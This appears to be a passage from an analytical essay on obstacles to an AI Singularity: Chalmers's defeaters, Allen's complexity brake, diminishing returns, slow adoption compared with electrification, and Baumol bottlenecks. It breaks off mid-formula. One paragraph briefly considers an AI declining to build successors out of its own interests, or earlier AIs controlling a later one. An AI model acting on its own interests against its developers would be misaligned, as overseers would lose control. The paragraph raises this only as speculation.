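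So Chalmers sets social obstacles aside without answering them. Prinz (2013), another commentator, pointed out that the likelihood of AI++ therefore depends on the likelihood of defeaters. If AI++ has a 90 per cent chance of arriving when there are no defeaters, and there is a 40 per cent chance that there are none, its overall chance is 36 per cent. Chalmers replied that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion. Hanson complained that this conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the deadline. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in three hundred years, which might bring people to AI+ level but nowhere near AI++.

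Some social obstacles fall outside the scheme. A hospital that refuses to consult a superintelligence, or a court that spends six years reviewing one of its proposals, doesn't stop anyone from creating intelligent systems. AI++ would still exist, and Chalmers's conclusion would be true. But if every institution did this, human affairs might go on much as before, and there would be no Singularity in the sense used here.

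### Four questions to ask about an obstacle

Chalmers's groups tell us what kind of obstacle we are dealing with, but not which claim it threatens. Four questions help with that:

- Does it slow the process or cap it?
- Must it hold everywhere, so that one exception defeats it?
- Does it last?
- Would the process itself remove it?

An obstacle that slows each step delays the Singularity. A cap, meaning a level that the process can never pass, would prevent a Singularity only if it were too low for one. Physics imposes some cap, because no machine can become infinitely fast or intelligent. But Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are close to that cap, and it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it.

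Exceptions matter most when the obstacle is that people decline to do something. If twenty organisations could build superhuman AI, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of deciding to, the chance that at least one would decide to is 18 per cent in the first year and 87 per cent within ten years. Real organisations aren't independent, since a treaty or a shared scare can restrain them all at once, and rivalry can push them all forward. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent AI because of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. A single exception matters less once the machines exist and the obstacle is slow adoption, because one hospital's enthusiasm for them has little effect on medicine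 as a whole.

The more time a claim allows for the Singularity to happen, the longer an obstacle must last to make the claim false. Thirty years of public hostility could make a forecast for 2045 wrong, but it would not affect Chalmers's conclusion, which allows for centuries. The claim that the Singularity will eventually happen would be false only if the hostility were permanent or led to something permanent, such as human extinction.

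A shortage of skilled engineers may delay the first AI but not later ones, if AIs can do engineering by then. Chalmers likewise expects AI+ systems to find new ways of exploiting energy. Such help comes only once there are AIs to provide it, so it can't relieve shortages that keep people from building the first ones. Progress toward AI can also make an obstacle worse. Chalmers thinks it possible that most people will turn against human-level AI as it comes closer.

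An obstacle bears on whether a Singularity will eventually happen only if it keeps progress below the level of a Singularity, has no exceptions that would undo it, is permanent, and cannot be removed by the process itself. To bear on whether a Singularity is possible, it must also follow from physics, computation or the nature of intelligence.

### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a well-known technical objection, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They were answering Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicts the event around 2045. In the extracts included in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they concede early on that a singularity of this kind "might one day occur".

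Allen and Greaves regard Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, the rule that information technology improves exponentially, as a description of past progress that doesn't guarantee the trend will continue. They also think it takes too little account of software. Running today's programs faster won't produce a superhuman mind, they argue, and writing better ones requires a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers have barely begun to acquire. In a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they argue that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards this understanding, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

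*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, finds three routes to the software in Allen and Greaves's article: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The article's argument works only if none of the three succeeds by 2045, so showing that each is unlikely isn't quite enough. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The figure would be lower if the chances are linked, as they probably are, since poor brain science would hold back both of the first two routes. AI Impacts' more basic criticism is that Allen and Greaves say there is far to go and progress is slow but measure neither, so nobody can tell from their argument whether the work will be finished by a particular year.

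Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *Technology Review*. He wrote that unpredictable research projects can add up to a predictable trend, just as a gas obeys precise laws although its molecules move at random. Individual technologies do reach their limits, but the pressure to find a replacement grows as a limit approaches, as it did in the 1950s when engineers neared the limit of how small they could make vacuum tubes. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed. It has about 100 trillion connections, but the genome has room for only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design, so most of the structure must be repetition. Kurzweil estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising units.

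The point about the genome is a good reason to doubt that the complexity brake is a cap, because it limits how much design there is to understand. But we can't infer from it how long the understanding will take. A few pages of computer code can take months to understand if nobody remembers what they were for. The appeal to vacuum tubes has a similar gap, since past replacements don't guarantee that the next one will arrive in time for 2045.

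The brake is therefore a technical obstacle that affects the date, because it slows progress without capping it. A single method that works without a theory of the brain would avoid it. Another commentator, Igor Aleksander, had argued that we would need to understand ourselves completely to build a machine more intelligent than people. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a quite different route from ours. Even if researchers had to copy the brain, he thought three centuries would be enough, roughly one for cells and their connections, one for whatever internal structure remained, and one for the body and its surroundings. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Someone can concede that the brain is this complex and still expect AI eventually.

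Many people who take the Singularity seriously were never committed to 2045 as its date. In the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one commenter objected to the words "on schedule" and guessed that more people there believed in the God of the Bible than in Kurzweil's timetable.

### Possible but far off

The novelist Ramez Naam, who has also taught at Singularity University, concedes even more than Allen did. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he writes that nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents people from building digital minds, but he doesn't expect a Singularity "for quite a long time to come", for both technical and social reasons.

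On the technical side, he says that nobody is sure how to build a sentient machine. Copying a brain would avoid that problem, and he expects computers fast enough to run a copy by about 2035 to 2040. But someone would have to map the brain first. The best non-invasive scanners can't distinguish anything smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and the only method with enough detail requires cutting the brain into slices 30 nanometres thick, which kills the person. Even a perfect map might not be enough, because simulations leave out things that could matter, such as the receptors that drugs act on.

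On the social side, Naam thinks there is little reason to build a sentient machine. Few people want a self-driving car that has its own opinions, asks for a raise or won't enter certain neighbourhoods. Investors and universities would also rather avoid the awkward questions the research would raise, such as whether switching the machine off is murder.

These social reasons are about sentience. A machine could perhaps design its successors without being sentient, just as it could without understanding in Searle's sense. Chalmers avoids the issue by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. If ability is enough, the incentive to build such machines is easy to find, and OpenAI and several of its competitors now say openly that they are trying to build human-level AI. Naam's argument might still explain why nobody builds machines with feelings, but it gives little reason to expect machines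 with superhuman abilities to arrive late.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil's book. He accepts that people may have superintelligent AI and uploaded brains a century from now, though he thinks this is less likely than enthusiasts suppose. He does not think the prospect excuses anyone from dealing with war, poverty or climate change. The obstacle he emphasises is human folly. Whether folly affects the date or the possibility of the Singularity depends on how much damage it does. It delays the Singularity if governments underfund research for a generation, and may prevent it altogether if they destroy civilisation.

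### Machines that nobody wants

Charles Stross, who has written a good deal of science fiction about the Singularity, denies that it will ever happen. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), whose short version is "Santa Claus doesn't exist", he corrected readers who assumed that he expected one. According to *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011), the arguments concern human-level AI, the uploading of minds and life inside a simulation. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011), Stross rules out a hard takeoff, a slow takeoff and any other "AI-mediated exponential outburst". He would have had no reason to rule out a slow takeoff if he only thought that Kurzweil's date was too early.

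*Three arguments against the singularity* predicts machines that look after us and have no ambitions of their own. Such an AI would treat its owner's needs as its own, and would be no more likely to raise itself to a higher level of intelligence than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle" and ride off without you. The novelist Bruce Sterling similarly argues that nobody with money or power has a reason to pay for a Singularity.

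This is a social argument, since it is about what people want and will pay for, but if it were right it would defeat the eventual claim, even without a technical barrier. However, it is vulnerable to exceptions. Demand has to be missing everywhere and permanently, and one rich eccentric or one worried government could supply it. Stross's helpful machines could also take part in Good's loop without having ambitions of their own. If a machine treats its owner's needs as its own, and its owner runs an AI company and wants a better AI, the machine will set about designing one.

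Chalmers thinks machines might be unwilling to continue the loop even if people wanted them to. Their designers might have made them that way, or an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that creating a successor isn't in its interests. A believer in the Singularity can reply that one AI+ with a strong desire to build a more intelligent one would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that system comes first, but if others already exist, they may be able to control it.

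Robin Hanson's post *Stross on Singularity* quotes Stross admitting that he can't prove there won't be a singularity. Stross also says that uploading is "not obviously impossible" unless one believes that mind and body are separate substances, and he predicts long theological disputes if it ever becomes practical. Such disputes could lead some countries to ban uploading while others remain free to continue. His argument therefore doesn't count against the claim that a singularity is possible, and it is weaker against the claim that one will eventually come than his joke about Santa Claus suggests.

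### Diminishing returns

The objection that improvements get harder to find as machines get better is technical, but people use it against several different claims.

Naam argues against the speed claim by supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. That successor could design an AI about 19 per cent more intelligent than itself, and later AIs would level off at twice the intelligence of the first.

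The cap in this calculation depends on giving each generation a single attempt. Suppose instead that design work accumulates, that reaching intelligence I takes a total amount of work W = I², and that machines of intelligence I do work at the rate dW/dt = kI, where k is a constant. Then dI/dt = k/2, so intelligence rises by the same amount every year and never levels off. The difficulty is the same in both versions, and neither produces an explosion, but only the first has a cap. Naam's assumption, if correct, is therefore strong evidence against a sudden takeoff and much weaker evidence against an eventual Singularity. It is hard to know whether the assumption is correct, because he bases it on an analogy with approximate methods in computational chemistry, and nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind increases with its intelligence.

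His other example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people use computers to design better processors, which then help them design the next ones. The number of components on a chip doubled at roughly constant intervals, so the feedback did not produce a hard takeoff. But steady doubling is far from stagnation. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would double fifty times in a century.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives diminishing returns as one reason to doubt that machines' improvement will run away. He mainly attacks the speed claim, and he doesn't claim that machines will always remain below the human level. If a Singularity needs a runaway process, he also attacks the eventual claim. He says only that the Singularity "may" never be near, so his argument is a reason to lower P(ever), perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

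Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is more confident, but about a narrower claim. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. If he is right, the speed claim has lost its main support. But his argument doesn't rule out a slow Singularity, or even a fast one, since an implausible assumption may still be true.

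Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires each increase to have a certain minimum size, which rules out such a series by definition. That answers the logical point but leaves open whether real machines would keep improving by that much. Chalmers's evidence is that small differences in ability sometimes have enormous effects. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But one example from human history can't tell us much about machines many generations later. The result also depends on how we measure intelligence, because steady gains on one scale can be shrinking gains on another, such as a logarithmic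 one.

Few technical objections try to show that superintelligence, or AI++, is impossible. One comes from the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that ordinary computers can never create a system able to compute more than any ordinary computer can, and that AI++ would have to be such a system. Chalmers replied that even if mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class of computing systems, they differ greatly in intelligence, and that Bringsjord had given no reason to think people are near the top of the class. If Bringsjord's argument were sound, it would rule out superintelligence, not just delay it.

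### Two distinctions that cross

We can now place the main examples according to whether an obstacle is social or technical and which claim it would damage if it were real:

| Obstacle | Near-term claim | Speed claim | Eventual claim | Possibility claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Allen's complexity brake | Naam's squared difficulty; Thorstad's case against rapid growth | Diminishing returns, if they end in a low cap | Bringsjord's limit on what computers can create |
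| Social | Naam's lack of incentives | Slow adoption by firms and institutions | Stross's and Sterling's missing demand, if it lasted everywhere and for good | None |

Every combination of the two distinctions occurs, except that no social obstacle bears on the possibility claim. Which of the other columns an obstacle belongs in can depend on how large it is and how long it lasts. If the complexity brake became so strong that human scientists stopped making progress, and no other route to AI worked, Allen's objection to 2045 would also become an objection to every later date.

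## Slow adoption by firms, institutions and the public

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide productive use. A long lag need not prevent anyone from building superhuman AI, but it can postpone the Singularity, because AI will change little while hardly anyone uses it. People who expect powerful AI soon but its effects much later base that view mostly on this lag. There is good historical evidence that such lags exist, but weaker evidence that AI will have a long one.

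### Why a usable technology spreads slowly

An insurance company might be able to buy a cheap program that settles household claims as accurately as its staff do. But if the company keeps its claims in a 1990s database that no outside program can read, it also has to pay to build a connection and correct thousands of old records. Economists call such spending complementary investment, and it can far exceed the cost of the technology.

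Next, the company has to reorganise the work. Suppose a claim spends one day with a claims handler and nine days waiting for a surveyor's visit and a manager's signature. A program that does the handler's part in a second cuts the total from ten days to nine. The company would gain much more by letting the program approve small claims, but then it would have to rewrite the surveyors' contracts and persuade the managers to give up a task. It also has to train the staff, mainly to recognise the cases the program gets wrong.

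Other delays come from outside the claims department. The lawyers want to know who pays if the program wrongly refuses a claim, and until they have an answer, a person will sign every decision. The purchasing rules require a security review, a tender and a place in next year's budget. Customers have to trust the result, and one publicized mistake can undo the trust built by a year of good service. If each of these six steps takes six months, the company needs three years to do them in sequence and six months to do them all at once. Real companies fall somewhere in between, because some steps depend on others. For example, a company can't train staff for a process it hasn't designed yet.

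Managers also have good reason to wait, because next year's program will probably be better, and by then a competitor may have discovered what goes wrong.

### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly in his own time, even though inventions such as microelectronics were appearing quickly. Thomas Edison had a lamp in 1879 and power stations in 1881, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

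Devine (1983) reports that electric motors provided about 78 per cent of factory power by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. He considered the change from steam to electricity perhaps the most rapid and complete energy transition of the period, so in his view David's example of slow adoption was unusually fast for its time.

Much of the delay came from the design of factories. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how a single massive engine in a steam-powered factory turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts and gears carried the motion to every loom, punch and press. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the old shafting. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) calls this "group drive", because each motor drove a group of related machines.

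The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. A factory without overhead shafts didn't need heavy walls to support them, so it could be a light, single-storey building. The owner could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them and alter one department without stopping the others. But an owner usually had to build a new factory to get these gains, and it did not pay to replace an old one that still worked.

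From around 1914 to 1917, the real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially, partly because political changes had freed the utilities from regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier, so owners had a stronger reason to use their workers' time well. The 1920s were also a good decade for investment in new plants.

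Productivity growth came late but was then rapid. David and Wright report that manufacturers' output, relative to the labour and capital they used, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. At those rates, productivity rose by at least 63 per cent in ten years, compared with at most 35 per cent in the previous thirty.

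This history therefore only partly supports the view that AI's effects will be gradual. An observer in 1910 would have been right that electricity had done little for factory productivity, but wrong to expect the same for another thirty years. Effects that are long delayed can still arrive quickly once enough of the old equipment is gone. The comparison with AI is also loose. A company can change its software without altering its buildings, but it still has job descriptions, contracts and habits, and it is hard to say how long those take to change.

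### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. The technologies include steamships, railways, telephones, cars, electricity, MRI scanners and the internet. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's growth curve. In their model, use of a new technology rises steeply at first and flattens as the technology ages. If one country's merchant fleet is still on the steep part of the curve when another's has reached the flat part, and income differences don't explain this, the country on the steep part must have started later. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), puts the adoption of steam and motor ships at 1813 in the United States,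 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

The method dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology's invention in a little under a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. Comin and Hobijn discarded these estimates, along with some that were too imprecise, and kept 836.

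The spread around the average is also wide. In the 2008 version the mean is 47 years, the median is 35 and the standard deviation is 39. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another spread 4.3 years faster. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

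Comin and Hobijn point out that the decline in lags can't continue for ever. At that rate, a lag of 15 years would shrink to nothing for a technology invented 35 years later. Part of the trend may also come from the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in 1980 can't show a lag of more than 23 years, even if some countries eventually take fifty. This problem is smaller for older technologies, which show much the same trend. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. It also finds that lags have declined, and puts the average lag at 41 years.

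But Comin and Hobijn's 45-year lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, so it can't simply be added to the date of a new AI system. Factories in the United States had electric motors by the 1880s, so most of the delay that David describes would come after that lag ends. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies but falling behind in how much they use them.

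The 45-year average is too long for the leading countries, however, because it includes countries that started a century late. The United States and Britain adopted new technologies much sooner than the rest of the world. A transformation that began in California could upset most people's expectations before it reached the slowest country.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: the invention of methods, such as large language models; the development of products that use them; and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and adapt to them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan suggests measuring methods with benchmarks, products with studies of how much they help users, early adoption with surveys, and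 adaptation with economic statistics. A model that passes a law exam is an advance in methods, whereas adaptation would include law firms hiring fewer juniors and no longer billing by the hour. News reports about AI often cover advances in methods, but predictions about society depend on how organisations adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for slow adoption comes from about 50 applications of machine learning that make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most use simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none uses the methods behind today's chatbots. One major reason is safety, since complicated models are hard to test under every condition they will meet. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, for example, seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it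 missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The failure was technical, but such failures make hospitals cautious, and that caution is a social obstacle that may outlast the technical faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption holds back the technology itself. As self-driving cars improved, their makers could test them in more realistic traffic and collect better data, which improved the cars further. Because mistakes on the road are dangerous, each round of testing could be only somewhat larger than the last, and the process took over two decades. By contrast, the program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will also need experiments on people and organisations to discover much that is new in medicine or economics, and they think society probably won't allow such experiments to multiply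 quickly.

They hold that AI's effects would arrive slowly even if researchers could speed up progress in methods without limit. That makes the essay an unusually clear case against the speed claim and against claims with early dates. Slow adoption would not, by itself, make superhuman AI impossible or stop it from eventually changing the world.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later defence of the thesis, adds that people's reactions can't be predicted from the technology alone. Most observers did not foresee how many people would turn to AI companions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not materialised. The thesis's own forecast is uncertain for the same reason, since the public might take to AI faster than it took to electricity, or turn against it.

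### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters, although the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors, for example, started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to buy tools such as sepsis predictors. By 2025 the group could cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. People can use chatbots without a contract, training or their employer's permission because chatbots are general and easy to talk to.

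This is a good reply to the claim that people in cautious professions will avoid AI for decades, but it is less convincing about the effects of their using it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is a little like a factory owner who attaches an electric motor to the old shaft. She may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital's number of beds, billing system and rules about who may prescribe stay the same. Personal use spreads quickly because it requires no reorganisation, but reorganisation produced the largest gains in the factories.

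The boldest adopters also matter more when they can replace the others. An online shop that runs on AI can take customers from its rivals within months, but a judge who uses AI cannot take cases from the court in the next county. The AI Futures Project expects politicians and their staff, the armed forces, and the AI companies to matter most. The AI companies can adopt their own systems without waiting for anyone else.

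The group also rejects the argument from self-driving cars. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the twenty years that the cars needed can't be a fixed requirement. They reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which may improve. The example shows that so much practice isn't necessary in principle, but it doesn't show when machines will learn as efficiently as teenagers, who also have about sixteen years of experience of the physical world before their first lesson.

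*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields and that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness. It objects to the word "normal" because AI might still do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human, which could be true even if adoption takes a long time.

### A joint statement

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they agree on. Its co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

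The agreement depends on "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology. They expect people to move to other tasks when AI automates one, and industries to hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems and build what is needed around them. Neither side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it within the next decade, because it could also take over the tasks people moved to.

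Researchers still disagree about how anyone could get to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it needs a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the loop's speed. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

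According to the statement in *Asterisk*, strong AGI within a decade would mean that the normal-technology view had failed or was no longer useful. Narayanan and Kapoor have thus named their obstacle, its rough size and a result that would count against it, so it would be unfair to accuse them of making excuses. They also accept that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. They therefore disagree with *AI 2027* much less about the eventual outcome than about dates, although they regard the end of a gradual route to strong AGI as too distant to foresee or plan for.

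### Working around institutions

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between these two in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, and asked what would still hold them back. His answers included the speed at which cells grow, missing data, systems too complex to predict, and people's laws, habits and fears. He cited nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but achieved much less than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear.

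Amodei expects these limits to be severe at first and to weaken as the AIs find ways around them. The AIs might replace some animal experiments with tests on cells, or help design faster clinical trials. Only the limits set by the laws of physics would remain. He concludes that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is roughly ten times the normal speed, but still much slower than the sudden change Vinge had in mind.

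Amodei's argument is strongest where an institution is slow because the technology is mediocre. Trials of a drug that barely works need many patients and a long time to detect any benefit, while regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. But those vaccines arrived in an emergency, with governments paying and most of the public eager to have them. A better method for settling planning disputes would have none of these advantages. Amodei also worried that some people would refuse the benefits of AI, as some refuse vaccines, and an AI that respects their wishes can't override their refusal.

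### How many people and firms use AI

Recent figures can support either camp, because "adoption" can mean anything from trying a chatbot once to reorganizing a company around AI. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, used ChatGPT every week, though a weekly user may send only one message.

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, about 18 per cent said in November 2025 that they used AI. The question was broader than the bureau's earlier one, so comparing this figure with older results would exaggerate the growth. *The state of AI in 2025* (November 2025), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, asked about earnings and about agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

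| Group | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | any use of generative AI | 40% |
| US working hours, August 2024 | hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% |
| Doctors, about 2024 | using ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% |
| Government employees, 2025 | using AI daily or several times a week | 51% |
| US firms, November 2025 | using AI, on the Census Bureau's broader question | about 18% |
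| McKinsey's respondents, 2025 | organisation is scaling AI agents | 23% |
| McKinsey's respondents, 2025 | any effect of AI on earnings | 39% |

The first two rows come from the same study, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite. They add that this amount of use would raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the shares of working hours, so the estimate assumes that people get about 25 per cent more done in the hours when they use AI. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. Hours are a poor measure for some decisions, but most of the economy consists of work that takes hours.

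If the Census figure rose from 18 per cent by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in a little over five years. If it started at that pace but grew by a constant percentage each month, it would take about three years. Either would be fast compared with electrification, but the two measures are very different. The Census survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot for its advertisements as an adopter, whereas David measured the share of factory power that came from electric motors.

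Fewer than half of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect on earnings. Firms may be paying for the new equipment years before they learn to use it well, as David's history suggests. Competition may be passing the gains on to customers as lower prices, or the gains may be small. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Social shear

People also adopt a technology unevenly, which averages don't show. Finney, who set out his idea of "social shear" in full in an exchange with Hanson (Finney and Hanson 1998), thought this unevenness could become dangerous. Some people would hang back because of existing equipment and natural conservatism, others would push ahead as fast as they could, and still others would try to hold society together. In engineering, shear is the strain on a material when its layers slide in different directions, and Finney added that it "often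 resolves itself catastrophically".

Comin and Hobijn's later findings partly support Hanson's reply that society had always had more ideas than it could absorb. Societies have lived with long adoption lags for two centuries, and the average lag has fallen, so the rate at which people absorb change isn't fixed. Comin and Mestieri's results fit Finney's picture better, because the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use new technologies has widened. But that divergence took generations, and most of it was between countries. Finney was imagining a similar split within one society over a few years, which is harder to compare with the past.

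Uneven adoption could make it hard to say when a Singularity had happened. A few companies and their customers might be living in a world that none of them had expected while most towns still looked much as they do now.

### From the machine to its effects

Suppose somebody builds superhuman AI in 2035. The main effects arrive around 2040 if wide use takes another 5 years, around 2050 if it takes 15, and around 2080 if it takes 45. A forecast of superhuman AI by 2045 would be right in all three cases, but a forecast of a Singularity by 2045 would be right only in the first. Writers who treat the two forecasts as the same can make slow adoption seem to refute both.

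The lag for such a machine would probably be shorter than for electric motors, because the machine could help with its own adoption. At the insurance company, it could connect the old database, redesign the process and train the staff. But it couldn't decide who is liable for its mistakes, approve its own purchase or make customers trust it. If those steps took five years whatever the machine did, AI couldn't shorten the lag to less than five years. A new company with no old database and no cautious managers might take less than five years, but it would still need customers and a licence.

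Slow adoption can also delay the development of AI if developers depend on their users. David and Wright found that American power stations became much more efficient between 1910 and 1920, partly because utilities were serving larger areas, so the spread of electricity improved the technology. AI companies similarly get data and revenue from their customers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI systems have little left to learn from the internet, slow adoption by hospitals and courts will delay the next model as well as the use of the current one. But the data will keep accumulating as long as adoption continues.

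The more serious possibility is that investors stop paying for new models while firms are still learning to use the old ones. They may lose patience if most of those firms keep reporting no effect on their earnings. A fifteen-year lag in adoption would then delay AI research by much more than fifteen years, unless someone with other reasons to build the machines, such as a government, took over the funding.

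## Economic bottlenecks: when they delay rapid growth and when they cap it

Even if every firm adopted AI on the day it became available, output might grow slowly, because production needs many inputs at once and AI would supply only some of them. Such a bottleneck can delay rapid growth or prevent it, depending on whether the shortage ends.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that some kinds of work hardly become more productive. A hairdresser today gives about as many haircuts an hour as one did a century ago, while a factory worker makes many times as many goods. But hairdressers' wages have to keep up with factory wages, or too few people would become hairdressers. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to goods, and if customers still want about as many of them, hairdressing takes up a growing share of spending and employment.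 Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose half of all workers make goods and half cut hair, and people always want goods and haircuts in the same proportion. Productivity rises by 5 per cent a year in the factories and not at all in the salons. The economy grows by about 2.5 per cent a year at first. After 50 years, 92 per cent of workers are cutting hair and growth has fallen to about 0.4 per cent, although factory productivity is still rising by 5 per cent a year.

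The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If it is below 1, the slow sector ends up with most of the spending and holds growth down to its own rate. If it is above 1, buyers switch so heavily to whatever gets cheaper that the fast sector ends up with most of the spending. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked at 89 kinds of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink slightly as a share of the total. The cost disease is therefore real, but he estimates it has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

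### A ceiling on output

The same thing can happen inside production. If a car maker can weld and paint a million cars a day but inspect only a thousand, it sells only a thousand. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), treats every task in the economy as a "weak link" of this kind, an idea from earlier work by Michael Kremer and by Jones. In the paper's model, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

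The usual way to express this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Output depends on an automated input and a human input, each with a weight, and the elasticity determines how far plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other:

Y = [(1 − h) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + h × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, X is the automated input, H is the human input, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and h is the share of tasks left to people, weighted by what they cost at the start. Y, X and H all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets and the one outside equal −1, and the formula becomes much simpler:

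Y = 1 / ((1 − h)/X + h/H)

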